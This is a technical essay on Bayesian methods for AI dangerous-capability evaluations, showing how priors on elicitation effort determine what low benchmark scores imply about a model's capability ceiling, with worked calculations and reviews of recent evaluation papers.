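Analysts often describe a prior for a success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After k successes in n tasks, a prior of Beta(a, b) becomes a posterior of Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every success rate as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1. The Jeffreys prior comes from a rule that gives equivalent answers whichever scale the analyst uses, so it partly addresses Berger's complaint that a flat prior hides a choice of scale.

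| Result | Prior | Average estimate of p | p is below this with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Uniform | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| 0 of 20 | Jeffreys | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| 0 of 2,000 | Uniform | 0.050% | 0.150% |
| 0 of 2,000 | Jeffreys | 0.025% | 0.096% |

The two upper limits differ by 4.3 percentage points after 20 failures and by about 0.05 points after 2,000. By then, the choice of prior no longer matters for most purposes.

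One average is still twice the other, so the two priors agree less than they appear to. An attacker planning 2,000 attempts would expect one success under the uniform prior and half a success under Jeffreys. The prior's influence is harder to remove when the results are a long run of zeros. If the model had solved 200 of the 2,000 tasks, the averages would be 10.04% under the uniform prior and 10.02% under Jeffreys.

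### Default priors in recent work on model evaluations

Researchers who apply Bayesian methods to model evaluations tend to use uniform priors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to the usual formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem and so needs many independent results. When a model scores 0 of 20, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if 20 failures had proved that p is exactly zero. They recommend a uniform prior so that the benchmark results, rather than anyone's strong beliefs about the model, determine the error bars.

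To test this, they simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level even with far fewer questions. The main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian intervals, because the true success rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. But Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

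*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayes@N, which runs each question several times and can sort the answers into categories such as correct, partly correct or refused. The paper proves that when Bayes@N starts from a uniform prior over the categories, it ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy, so the prior can't favour one model over another.

They also suggest using results from an older version of a model as the prior for a newer one, which could make rankings settle faster. This would be risky in a dangerous-capability evaluation. Suppose the old version failed a task in all ten attempts and the new one solves it in two of four. Their formula then estimates the new model's success rate at 3/16, or 19%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. The old results would partly hide the jump in ability that evaluators are looking for.

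Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, estimate where a new model ranks among six older GPT models. Without other information, they choose the prior that assumes as little as possible, following the principle of maximum entropy. They call the resulting estimates "objectively calibrated".

Following the principle, Xiao and colleagues spread the prior evenly over a scale of ability, but they have to choose the scale. They use the success rate on 50 questions that they selected. The best of the older models, o1, scored 82%, which leaves 18% of the scale above it, so a new model starts with an 18% probability of being better than o1. If the questions were harder and o1 scored 40%, that probability would be 60%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions and comparison models reflects "inherent human preference and experience".

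These methods are objective to the extent that the analyst's opinion of a particular model has little or no influence on the estimate. This is useful, and with 20 tasks it makes a real difference to the error bars. But all three methods estimate how well a model does in the set-up that the testers used, and none of their formulas has a term for effort. A developer who spent three days on a scaffold could use any of them to get a well-calibrated estimate, but only of how the model performs with that scaffold.

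### Why more data does not settle the ceiling

With p = θr, the probability of k successes is

P(k | θ, r) = C(n, k) · (θr)^k · (1 − θr)^(n − k)

The scores depend only on the product θr, so they can't distinguish a low ceiling (low θ) from weak elicitation (low r). Statisticians call θ non-identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not determine it.

Suppose the testers ran so many tasks that everyone knows p is exactly 0.1. The ceiling must then lie between 0.1 and 1, because r can't be more than 1. Let every reader have a uniform prior on θ, and write g(r) for a reader's prior density on the realised share. For each value of θ, r has to equal 0.1/θ, and the posterior density of θ is proportional to

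g(0.1/θ) · (1/θ), for θ between 0.1 and 1

The factor 1/θ comes from changing variables from r to p. The same small range of p corresponds to a narrower range of r when θ is larger.

A reader with a uniform prior on r has g(r) = 1, so the density is proportional to 1/θ. The area under 1/θ from any point a up to 1 is ln(1/a), which gives

P(θ > 0.5) = ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.30

A second reader trusts the testers more and has a Beta(5, 1) prior on r, with an average of 0.83. Now g(r) = 5r⁴ and the density is proportional to 1/θ⁵, so

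P(θ > 0.5) = (0.5⁻⁴ − 1)/(0.1⁻⁴ − 1) = 15/9,999 ≈ 0.0015

One reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model could solve more than half the tasks, and the other thinks there is a 0.15% chance. They agree about the score, the tested success rate p and the prior on ability. Testing the model on another million tasks would not bring their estimates closer, because they already know p exactly.

The table also includes a reader who distrusts the testers and has a Beta(1, 5) prior on r, with a mean of 0.17. It shows what happens when all the model's scores are zero.

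| Prior on the realised share r | P(θ > 0.5) if p is exactly 0.1 | After 0 of 20 | After 0 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 1), trusts the testers | 0.15% | 0.12% | below 0.0001% |
| Uniform | 30% | 19% | 8.5% |
| Beta(1, 5), distrusts them | 63% | 31% | 11% |

If every task fails, all three readers move towards "incapable", but two of them move extremely slowly. For the reader with the uniform prior, the probability of "capable" after n failures is about ln 2/(ln n + 0.58), so bringing it below 2% would take roughly 600 trillion failures. The reader who trusts the testers gets there at once, mostly because her prior treats a very small r as almost impossible.

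### What statisticians say about non-identified quantities

Some Bayesians have been relaxed about this problem. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) quote Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". In a sense he was right, since each reader in the table gets a valid posterior. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), but says that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data are uninformative about some quantity, whose posterior is identical to its prior.

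For the evaluation example, we can work out what that quantity is. Taking logarithms of p = θr gives

ln p = ln θ + ln r

This splits the model's shortfall from a perfect score into a part due to limited ability and a part due to limited elicitation. Let s = ln θ/ln p be the share due to ability. If θ and r have independent uniform priors, s also has a uniform prior and is independent of p. Its posterior is therefore uniform after any score on any number of tasks, so the results can't help a reader who starts with no idea how much of a low score to blame on the model. The 30% figure follows because, when p = 0.1, θ exceeds 0.5 exactly when s is below ln 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.30.

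Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, gives the general rule. The analyst divides the unknowns into a part that completely determines how the data behave (here p) and a remainder (here θ). Unlimited data reveal p exactly, but the reader's belief about θ ends up as the prior they would have given θ if they had been told p at the start.

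Gustafson also points out that this can leave a reader knowing more than expected, because the first part often limits the possible values of the second. Here θ cannot be below p, so if p were 0.6 instead of 0.1, all three readers would be certain that θ is above 0.5, whatever they thought of the testers. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) describes such cases, between full identification and none, as partially identified. Disagreement about effort therefore matters most for low scores, which developers use to justify going ahead without safeguards.

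Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* how a Bayesian summary can hide this. The values the data can't exclude form the identified set, which runs from 0.1 to 1 in the example with p = 0.1. With enough data, the range a Bayesian reports as most probable leaves out part of that set. The reader with the uniform prior on r would report a 95% range for θ of 0.10 to 0.89, and the reader who trusts the testers would report 0.10 to 0.21. The scores don't rule out a ceiling of 0.5 or 0.9, but anyone who saw only the second range would think they did. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the identified set and information about the prior within it alongside the Bayesian range.

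Some statisticians would leave out the prior and report only the set. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) notes that the conclusion then holds whatever prior a reader prefers, but keeps the full posterior because useful prior information can improve the estimate. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian analysis converges on the correct set as data grow. After a failed test, however, the set includes nearly every possible value. A model that scores 0 of 20 could have a ceiling anywhere from about zero to 1, so a developer that reported only this range could never clear a model.

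Another option is to simplify the analysis until the data can determine everything. Gustafson calls this the conventional advice in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, and questions whether it is always wise. A developer that reads failure as inability follows this advice by setting r = 1. Its report may contain no explicit prior, but r = 1 is a prior with all its weight on one point, more extreme than any in the table. In the p = 0.1 example, the developer would conclude that θ is exactly 0.1.

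### Getting help from a different kind of data

The premise is about scores from a single set-up, and other data can be more informative. Gustafson's 2009 paper discusses a medical version of the problem, in which researchers want to know how common a condition is but have only imperfect tests. With one test that misses an unknown share of cases, they can't tell a rare condition from a bad test. Two tests with independent errors can settle the question if researchers give both to two populations with different rates of the condition.

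Evaluators could try something similar with two scaffolds, A and B, built by separate teams. Suppose each solves some of the tasks within the model's ceiling, and that A's solving a task makes B no more or less likely to solve it. The two scaffolds then succeed at rates θ·r_A and θ·r_B, and both solve the same task at a rate of θ·r_A·r_B. Multiplying the separate rates and dividing by the joint one leaves θ. If each scaffold solves 10% of the tasks and they have 5% in common, then

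θ = (0.10 × 0.10)/0.05 = 0.20

and each scaffold has realised half of the ceiling. Ecologists estimate the size of fish populations in much the same way, by seeing how many fish from one catch turn up in the next.

This method depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Gustafson notes that two medical tests with similar chemistry tend to make the same mistakes, and that researchers then can't determine how common the condition is, even with a third population that gives them as many measurements as unknowns. Scaffolds are likely to have the same problem, because they will often fail on the same tasks. This increases the overlap between their successes and makes the estimate of θ too low, which is more dangerous than making it too high. The method also needs some successes, because if both scaffolds score 0 of 20, the estimate is zero divided by zero.

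### When expectations change the effort

In all these calculations, r is a fixed number that readers try to guess. But evaluators choose how hard to try, partly based on what they think the model can do.

Suppose two evaluators test the same model on the 20 network attacks, using the same scaffold, and the model fails all 20 both times. The first evaluator expected this because the previous model also got 0, so she checks that the software ran and writes up the result. The second expected about eight successes, so he assumes something is broken. He spends two days reading transcripts and finds that the scaffold has been cutting off long command-line outputs. After he fixes the scaffold, the model succeeds at seven.

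Both evaluators acted honestly and reported what they found. Yet they report different scores for the same model because they began with different beliefs about it, and each now has a result that seems to confirm those beliefs.

Surprisingly high scores can cause the opposite problem. If the model had solved 12 tasks on the first try, the evaluator who expected failure would probably have searched the transcripts for cheating, while the one who expected success might have accepted the score without checking. Each evaluator is good at catching errors that produce results they didn't expect.

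So a failure is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who expected the model to succeed. After 20 failures, the reader with a 20% prior was left with an 11.2% probability that the model is capable, assuming a 50% chance that a fault hid the ability on every task. The 50% chance is reasonable for an evaluator who didn't look for faults. If the evaluator did look, and had a four-in-five chance of finding and fixing such a fault before the final run, the chance that one remained falls to 10% and the probability that the model is capable falls to 2.7%.

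A reader who sets aside their own prior may therefore still be relying on the evaluator's, which determined how long the work went on. To judge its influence, knowing what the evaluator did after the first score of zero would help more than knowing how many tasks the test had.

### When the reason for stopping matters

The evaluator who fixed the scaffold stopped once he had a score he could believe. Many scientists would object to that, but Bayesians usually ignore stopping plans, as Berger and Berry did in the vitamin trial. They justify this by the likelihood principle, which holds that two results carry the same evidence about an unknown quantity if their likelihoods are proportional.

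For example, one evaluator plans 20 attempts with a fixed set-up and gets one success. Another uses the same set-up but plans to stop at the first success, which comes on attempt 20. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the likelihoods are 20p(1 − p)^19 and p(1 − p)^19. The factor of 20 is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when anyone updates a prior. With a uniform prior, both evaluators conclude that p is below 20.7% with 95% probability. The standard non-Bayesian 95% upper limits depend on the plan, and are 21.6% for the first evaluator and 14.6% for the second.

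Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this property in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. Their method uses the results so far to choose the next prompt that will reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. They note that the posterior stays valid even though earlier results influence the choice of prompts, a guarantee that intervals assuming a sample size fixed in advance do not have. On two benchmarks for AI agents, one version of the method needed about 43% fewer runs than spreading them evenly.

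The principle does not excuse every reason for stopping. The probability of what a reader sees is really a product of two factors:

P(results | θ, r) × P(the evaluator stops there | results, θ, r)

The second factor cancels only if, given the results, it does not depend on θ or r. This condition holds for an evaluator who stops at the first success, and for one whose computing budget runs out on a date fixed beforehand. It also holds for an evaluator who tries scaffolds until one works and stops at the tenth, as long as the report gives the score and design of all ten. The reader then has ten results, each with its own realised share, and can ignore the plan behind them.

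If the report gives only the tenth scaffold's score, the reader is missing data and has to allow for how the evaluator chose what to publish. The second factor also matters if the evaluator stopped for a reason that isn't in the report. A developer that reports "0 of 20 after three days" may have stopped because the transcripts showed the model using its tools competently and then choosing hopeless attacks, which would suggest that r was fairly high and the model was the weak point. Or it may have stopped because the launch was on Monday, which would be no evidence about r.

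The evaluator might also have stopped early because she knew how the model had been trained and was sure it couldn't do the tasks. If her judgment is good, her decision to stop is some evidence that θ is low. But to use that evidence, a reader needs another prior, about how good her judgment is.

### Learning about effort from earlier models

A defender of evaluations can concede that the 20 scores contain no information about r and look for it in earlier tests. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) mentions that medicine has adopted priors based on past data on a large scale. It also cites work favouring expert opinion for quantities that the data at hand can't check. "Elicitation" in the title means getting a prior from an expert, not performance from a model. For the realised share, the experts would be the people who build scaffolds, and many of them work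 for the developer whose model is under test, so outsiders would find past data easier to trust.

Suppose a developer has recorded, for each of several earlier models, how what a three-day scaffold achieved compared with what the best later work achieved on the same tasks. The realised share averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a Beta(14, 6) prior has the same mean and standard deviation. If p is again exactly 0.1, the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is now less than three in a million. Anyone who accepts that the records apply to the new model will reach nearly the same answer, whatever they thought of the developer before.

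It is hard to know whether the records apply to a newer model, because measured gains from larger token budgets have tended to grow with newer models. In the earlier example of two models that both scored 5% under a tight token cap, the realised share was 0.63 for the older model and 0.17 for the newer one. An evaluator who applied the older model's share to the newer model would estimate its ceiling at 0.05/0.63, or about 8%, when it was 30%. Adding records from more models of the older generation would make the evaluator more confident in that wrong estimate.

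Evaluators could assume that r will fall as much in the next model generation as it did in the last. This is better than assuming no change, but the gains from splitting a budget among separate attempts have tended to shrink with newer models, so one trend will not hold for every kind of effort.

A more cautious developer could assign an 80% chance that its records apply to the new model and use a uniform prior on r for the remaining 20%. With p = 0.1, the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 then rises from a few in a million to about 8.5%. Almost all of that 8.5% comes from the case where the records don't apply. Even with careful records, people could therefore still disagree about the result, but they would be disagreeing about how likely the new model is to break the pattern rather than about the size of r.

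The developer can also look for evidence about that by checking how well the records up to each past generation would have predicted r for the next one. But each new generation adds only one such check. If all five of five predictions had been correct, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a failure next time would still be 45%, which would not rule out the 20% doubt.

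## Bayesian comparison of explanations for a low score

A developer that can't pin down the realised share r can still ask which of several explanations best accounts for a low score. Suppose a model attempts 20 network-attack tasks with a small token budget and solves 2. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model has little ability. Its ceiling θ is at most 20%, and the testers realised all of it.
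- The testers under-elicited the model. Its ceiling is between 50% and 100%, but they realised only a share r of it.
- The test is broken. The ceiling is between 50% and 100% and the testers realised all of it, but a faulty grading script lost an unknown share of the successes.

### Averaging over the unknown effort

None of these explanations gives a single probability for 2 of 20, because each leaves some quantities unspecified. A Bayesian analyst starts by giving every unknown quantity a prior. Here, let all values within the stated ranges be equally likely, with r (and the share of successes the script records) anywhere between 0 and 1. The analyst then works out the probability of 2 of 20 for each combination of values and averages the results, weighted by the prior. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. For under-elicitation, it is

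P(2 of 20 | under-elicited) = ∫∫ C(20, 2) · (θr)² · (1 − θr)^18 · π(θ) · π(r) dθ dr

where π(θ) and π(r) are the prior densities. Dividing one explanation's marginal likelihood by another's gives the Bayes factor.

The marginal likelihood is 19.6% for low ability and 6.6% for under-elicitation, so the Bayes factor is 3.0 in favour of low ability. A reader who starts with equal probabilities for all three explanations would end with 60% for low ability and 20% for each of the others.

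Under-elicitation does worse even though some values of θ and r fit the result as well as possible. It also allows for many results that didn't happen, such as 15 of 20, and had to spread its probability over all of them. Averaging therefore penalises an explanation for being compatible with almost anything. The size of the penalty depends on the prior for r, as the three readers from the earlier example would find:

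| Prior on the realised share r | Probability of 2 of 20 if under-elicited | Bayes factor for low ability |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 1), trusts the testers | 0.2% | about 90 |
| Uniform | 6.6% | 3.0 |
| Beta(1, 5), distrusts them | 15.2% | 1.3 |

The Bayes factor between under-elicitation and the broken test is exactly 1, because a share of successes lost in grading affects the score in the same way as a share lost to weak elicitation, and both shares have the same prior. It would stay at 1 whatever the score and however many tasks the testers added, because θ and r cannot be identified separately from the scores.

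### Averaging or taking the best case

An analyst who doesn't want to put a prior on r can use the profile likelihood, which takes the best-fitting r for each value of θ. The integrated likelihood averages over r instead. The table compares the two for a score of 2 out of 20, using a uniform prior on r for the average.

| Ceiling θ | Profile likelihood (best r) | Integrated likelihood (average over r) |
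|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| 50% | 28.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 28.5% | 4.8% |

The profile likelihood is the same for every ceiling from 10% to 100%, because some value of r makes the tested success rate exactly 10%. The integrated likelihood is about four times higher for a ceiling of 20% than for one of 100%. This difference comes entirely from the prior on r. A ceiling of 100% fits well only if the testers realised about a tenth of it, and the uniform prior puts little weight near r = 0.1.

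In *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters*, Berger, Liseo and Wolpert (1999) say that integration is perhaps the least studied way to remove a nuisance parameter, because people tend to see it as a by-product of Bayesian analysis. They think integrated likelihoods have considerable value in their own right, especially with default priors. Integrating over r often avoids problems that come from maximising over it, which treats the best-fitting value of r as if it were known.

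For dangerous-capability evaluations, it makes sense to publish both the profile likelihood and the integrated likelihood. The flat profile likelihood shows that a ceiling of 10% fits the score as well as one of 100%. A developer claiming that a low ceiling is more likely has to use the integrated likelihood and defend its prior on r.

### Running the test at two budgets

The three explanations make different predictions about other tests:

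| Explanation | The same model with a much larger budget | A known-capable model with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | Score stays low | Does well |
| Under-elicitation | Score rises | Does well |
| Broken test | Score stays low | Does badly |

Suppose the testers give the model a larger token budget and 20 new tasks from the same pool, and it solves 8. Before attributing the rise from 2 to 8 to the larger budget, they should check whether it could easily be luck.

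If the budget made no difference, both results came from one success rate p. With a uniform prior on p, the probability of getting both results is

C(20, 2) · C(20, 8) · ∫ p^10 · (1 − p)^30 dp ≈ 0.00069

The alternative explanation is that the two success rates are unrelated, each with its own uniform prior. A uniform prior makes every score from 0 to 20 equally likely, so each result has a probability of 1/21 and the pair has a probability of 1/441, or about 0.00227. Dividing this by 0.00069, the probability under a single shared rate, gives a Bayes factor of about 3.3 in favor of separate rates. An analyst who started at even odds would be 77% confident that the success rates differ.

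But the analyst probably thought a larger budget was more likely to help than to hurt. Requiring the success rate at the larger budget to be at least as high as at the smaller one rules out half of the possible pairs of rates and doubles the prior weight on each remaining pair. Almost all the pairs that fit the data meet this requirement, so the Bayes factor rises to about 6.5 and the analyst's confidence to 87%.

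Both priors are defensible, since larger budgets occasionally lower scores. But the choice between them nearly doubles the strength of the evidence from the same 40 results. Using the best-fitting rates instead of averages would give a ratio of 12.6, but this method is biased towards two rates, because two rates can be equal and so always fit at least as well as one.

The evidence would be much stronger if the testers had let the original 20 attempts run for longer. If six attempts that were unfinished at the small cap succeeded before reaching the large one, those successes would refute the claim that the budget made no difference.

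In this example, the result with the larger budget also counts against low ability. A model with a ceiling of 20% or less would solve 8 or more tasks at most 3.2% of the time. The testers still can't be sure that the grading script works, because it might have missed half of 16 real successes. They would need the known-capable model to check that.

### When a vaguer prior reverses the verdict

A wide prior can make a Bayes factor comparison less cautious, even if the analyst chose it to be cautious because it allows for effects of almost any size.

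Suppose the analyst expects the larger budget to multiply the odds of success by some factor. In the example, the odds went from 2:18 to 8:12, a factor of six. The prior allows any factor between 1 and a chosen maximum and is flat on a logarithmic scale, so a factor between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100 if the maximum is at least 100. The success rate at the small budget keeps its uniform prior.

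| Largest factor allowed | Bayes factor for a budget effect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 |

With a maximum of a trillion, the same data favour "the budget made no difference" by two to one. Most of the prior weight is now on enormous effects that the scores rule out, so the result is less probable under the budget-effect explanation. A wide enough prior could make the Bayes factor arbitrarily small, but the estimated size of the effect, assuming there is one, would hardly change between the rows of the table.

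This is the Jeffreys–Lindley problem, which is better known from large samples. If a model solved 1,000 of 10,000 tasks at the small budget and 1,085 of 10,000 at the large one, a standard significance test would give a P-value of 0.049, which conventionally counts as a real difference. But with uniform priors, the Bayes factor would favour a single success rate by 13 to 1. If the two rates were unrelated, each could have been anywhere between 0 and 100%, so rates this close would be a surprising coincidence.

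Both calculations are correct. The significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the rates were the same, while the Bayes factor compares that explanation with a specific alternative. But an evaluator who chose a wide prior because it seemed neutral could report evidence that extra effort doesn't matter. A prior based on how much larger budgets helped earlier models would be safer, although newer models may gain more.

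### Has the curve levelled off?

Testers who use several budgets get an effort curve, which they can describe as p(b) = θ · r(b), where b is the budget, θ is the ceiling, and r(b) is the fraction of the ceiling reached at that budget. If the curve has levelled off, they may conclude that r(b) is close to 1 and that the score is therefore close to θ.

A plateau is hard to establish with 20 tasks. Suppose the score is 8 of 20 at the second budget and 9 of 20 at a third, still larger one. With uniform priors, the Bayes factor favoring equal success rates at these two budgets over a higher rate at the third is only 2.1, and this advantage comes mostly from the alternative allowing very large rises. If the alternative were a rise of at most 10 percentage points, the Bayes factor would be close to 1, because a slow rise and a plateau predict nearly the same scores. A standard test with a 5% risk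 of a false alarm would need about 1,200 independent tasks at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 40% to 45%.

McFadyen and colleagues call their rule for a level curve, a rise of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, only a convention. They measured the rise over the last doubling of the budget, where the limit is 0.3 points. With 12 mathematics problems and five attempts at each, one lucky late success adds 1.7 points, enough to make a curve count as still rising. On the 71 cyber tasks, it took two late successes in 355 attempts. All ten models met that standard, which is better evidence than any single curve.

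A flat curve may also reflect the test's rules rather than the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues list turn limits, timeouts, poor handling of long records and too few chances to revise an answer as possible causes. When models got no feedback, the study's rule against repeated answers ended at least 92% of attempts on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Raising the token cap couldn't have helped in those attempts, because they ended before reaching it.

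The curve can look the same whether the ceiling or the rules caused the plateau, so measuring more points along it can't identify the cause, but changing another kind of effort might. On HealthBench, where scores had levelled off early, splitting the same total budget among ten attempts raised from 50% to 78% the share of conversations in which at least one answer met a fixed standard. The plateau had therefore not shown the best the models could produce, although a user would still have to recognise which attempts were good.

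### A statistical model with a term for effort

The methods in the previous section estimated success rates without including effort. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that can include it. The framework treats evaluation results as layered. An AI model makes repeated attempts at a task, the task belongs to a subject area, and several areas make up the test.

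HiBayES is a hierarchical model: it estimates all the layers together and uses data from each group to help estimate the others. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. It assumes that the groups in a layer vary around a shared average, so the estimate for a group with little data moves closer to that average. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average over all the answers is about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES put the overall figure midway between the results for the two areas.

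The framework's third example varies reasoning effort on GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI agents. It covers 165 tasks, four AI models that are now old, and 11,650 attempts. Simplified slightly, the equation is

log-odds of success = model + difficulty + γ · effort + task

where γ measures how much the log-odds change when reasoning effort goes up one level. There is a separate γ for each model at each of three difficulty levels. For o3-mini, γ was clearly positive at all three. For o1, it was positive on easy and medium tasks but not clearly different from zero on hard ones.

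The estimated effect of effort was also near zero for the other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, but the testers had run them only without reasoning. Testing a model at one effort level doesn't show how it would score at another, so these estimates mostly reflect a prior centred on zero. A reader who saw only the chart could easily conclude that effort didn't matter for these models.

On most GAIA tasks, a model either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used the beta-binomial, which allows success rates to vary from task to task. They compared three statistical models using WAIC, which estimates how well each would predict new data. The model with both an effort term and the beta-binomial did better than one with the effort term and a plain binomial, and better than a null model with neither. Luettgau and colleagues take this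 as evidence that effort matters, but the best model differs from the null model in two ways, so its lead can't all be credited to effort. Comparing models that differ only in the effort term would be a cleaner test. The clearly positive values of γ are more direct evidence that effort matters.

HiBayES needs some adapting before evaluators use it for dangerous capabilities. In the published examples, the prior on the average log-odds is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its weight on success rates between 12% and 88%. That prior is reasonable for ordinary benchmarks, and thousands of answers will usually outweigh it. But a model that scored 0 of 20 would have an estimated success rate of about 11% under that prior alone, compared with 4.5% under a uniform prior. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the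 data, which would reveal the problem.

The effort term also can't represent a ceiling of 40% on success, because if γ is positive, predicted success approaches 100% as effort increases. An analyst could add a ceiling as another unknown, but its estimated value would depend heavily on the prior unless the results covered the flat part of the curve.

I would not — 

at least with small samples — rely on the framework's rule for deciding that two results are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues treat performance as the same when one 95% interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose a model solves 400 of 1,000 tasks at a small budget and 3 of 5 at a large one. With uniform priors, the first interval runs from about 37% to 43%, and the second from below 25% to above 85%. The rule would call the results equivalent, although the larger budget might have doubled the success rate. The second interval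 contains the first only because five tasks say so little.

Hierarchical models still have advantages when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty and finds hierarchical Bayesian models the most stable on an agent benchmark. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole groups of results. The US standards agency NIST reports that models from a related family estimate uncertainty more efficiently when analysts specify them well. These models rely on more assumptions than simpler methods, but they provide some ways to check those assumptions.

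### Tasks that resemble one another

The Bayes factors for the two budgets assumed that the 20 tasks at each were independent. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, found that the prompts in every benchmark they examined formed clusters of similar wording. Their method groups similar prompts and gives each group one success rate with a uniform prior. It weights each possible number of groups by its marginal likelihood, using the same kind of integral as the comparison of one rate with two.

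They tried the method on four sets of adversarial prompts and two small language models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the 20 network attacks were only as informative as 10 independent ones, the results would be equivalent to 1 of 10 and 4 of 10. The Bayes factor for two unrelated rates would then fall from 3.3 to 1.3, and the one that assumes a larger budget can't hurt would fall from 6.5 to 2.4.

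However, similarity in wording does not reliably show which attacks failed for the same reason. The method would probably treat 20 differently worded attacks as separate even if they all failed because of one missing tool.

### Predicting results that the analyst has held back

Analysts can avoid much of the trouble with wide priors by comparing predictions instead of marginal likelihoods. They hide some results, fit each explanation to the rest and see which one gives the hidden results a higher probability. Llewellyn and colleagues did this by dividing their data into five parts and predicting each part from the other four. Both versions of their clustering method predicted better than the simpler methods in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

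In the two-budget example, an analyst can predict each of the 40 outcomes from the other 39. With uniform priors, the average probability (geometric mean) of the actual outcomes is 57.8% if the two budgets have unrelated rates and 55.6% if they share one rate. Multiplied over all 40 outcomes, this difference becomes a factor of 4.8 in favor of unrelated rates. Allowing the budget to multiply the odds by up to a trillion would barely affect this kind of comparison, because each prediction would be based on 39 outcomes that already rule out the enormous effects.

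The factor of 4.8 isn't a Bayes factor, so multiplying prior odds by it would not give a probability that the budget mattered. Predictive comparison also can't distinguish under-elicitation from a broken grading script when both predict the same scores.

To test whether a curve has levelled off, the analyst should hold back the results from the largest budget. Hiding individual tasks is a weak test of this, because it measures how well an explanation predicts similar tasks at budgets already tried. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, for example, an analyst with results up to 10 million tokens could have written down what a plateau and a rising curve each predicted for larger budgets. The plateau would have predicted no further successes, so the tasks that models solved only with more tokens would have counted against it.

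## Sensitivity analysis: how wrong the assumptions must be to change the conclusion

A developer with a low score can also test how much its verdict depends on the unknown realised share r. This is a sensitivity analysis, which recomputes a conclusion under different assumptions to see which of them it depends on. The developer can set a lowest plausible value for r and see which ceilings remain possible, find the value of r at which the verdict changes, or compute the posterior under many priors and report the full range of results.

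### Setting a floor under the effort

When p was exactly 0.1, the scores left every ceiling from 10% to 100% possible. Economists often face ranges like this. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues for reporting them because people can widely agree on conclusions from weak assumptions but may dispute those from strong ones.

Manski's best-known bounds concern the effects of treatments. Suppose half of a group of patients took a drug, and 60% of those patients recovered. The treated patients who recovered make up 30% of the whole group. Anywhere from none to all of the untreated half might also have recovered on the drug, so between 30% and 80% of the group would have recovered if everyone had taken it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that further assumptions can tighten such bounds, but that the true value is certain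 to lie inside them only if the assumptions hold.

For an evaluation, the useful further assumption is a floor, r_min, on the realised share. Since p = θr, it follows that

p ≤ θ ≤ p/r_min

with the upper limit capped at 1.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general version for a different problem. They want to know how common something is, such as toxic comments on a website, when the only evidence is the labels that language models give and the labels may be wrong. The share of comments that are toxic plays the part of θ, and the rate at which the models catch them plays the part of r. Suppose the models flag a share p of all comments, catch at least a share a of the toxic ones and correctly pass at least a share b of the harmless ones. Then

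(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

The evaluator's bounds come from setting a = r_min and b = 1 (no false successes). If up to 1% of the tasks beyond a model's ability were wrongly scored as successes, b could be as low as 0.99, and the lower bound for p = 0.1 would fall from 10% to 9.1%.

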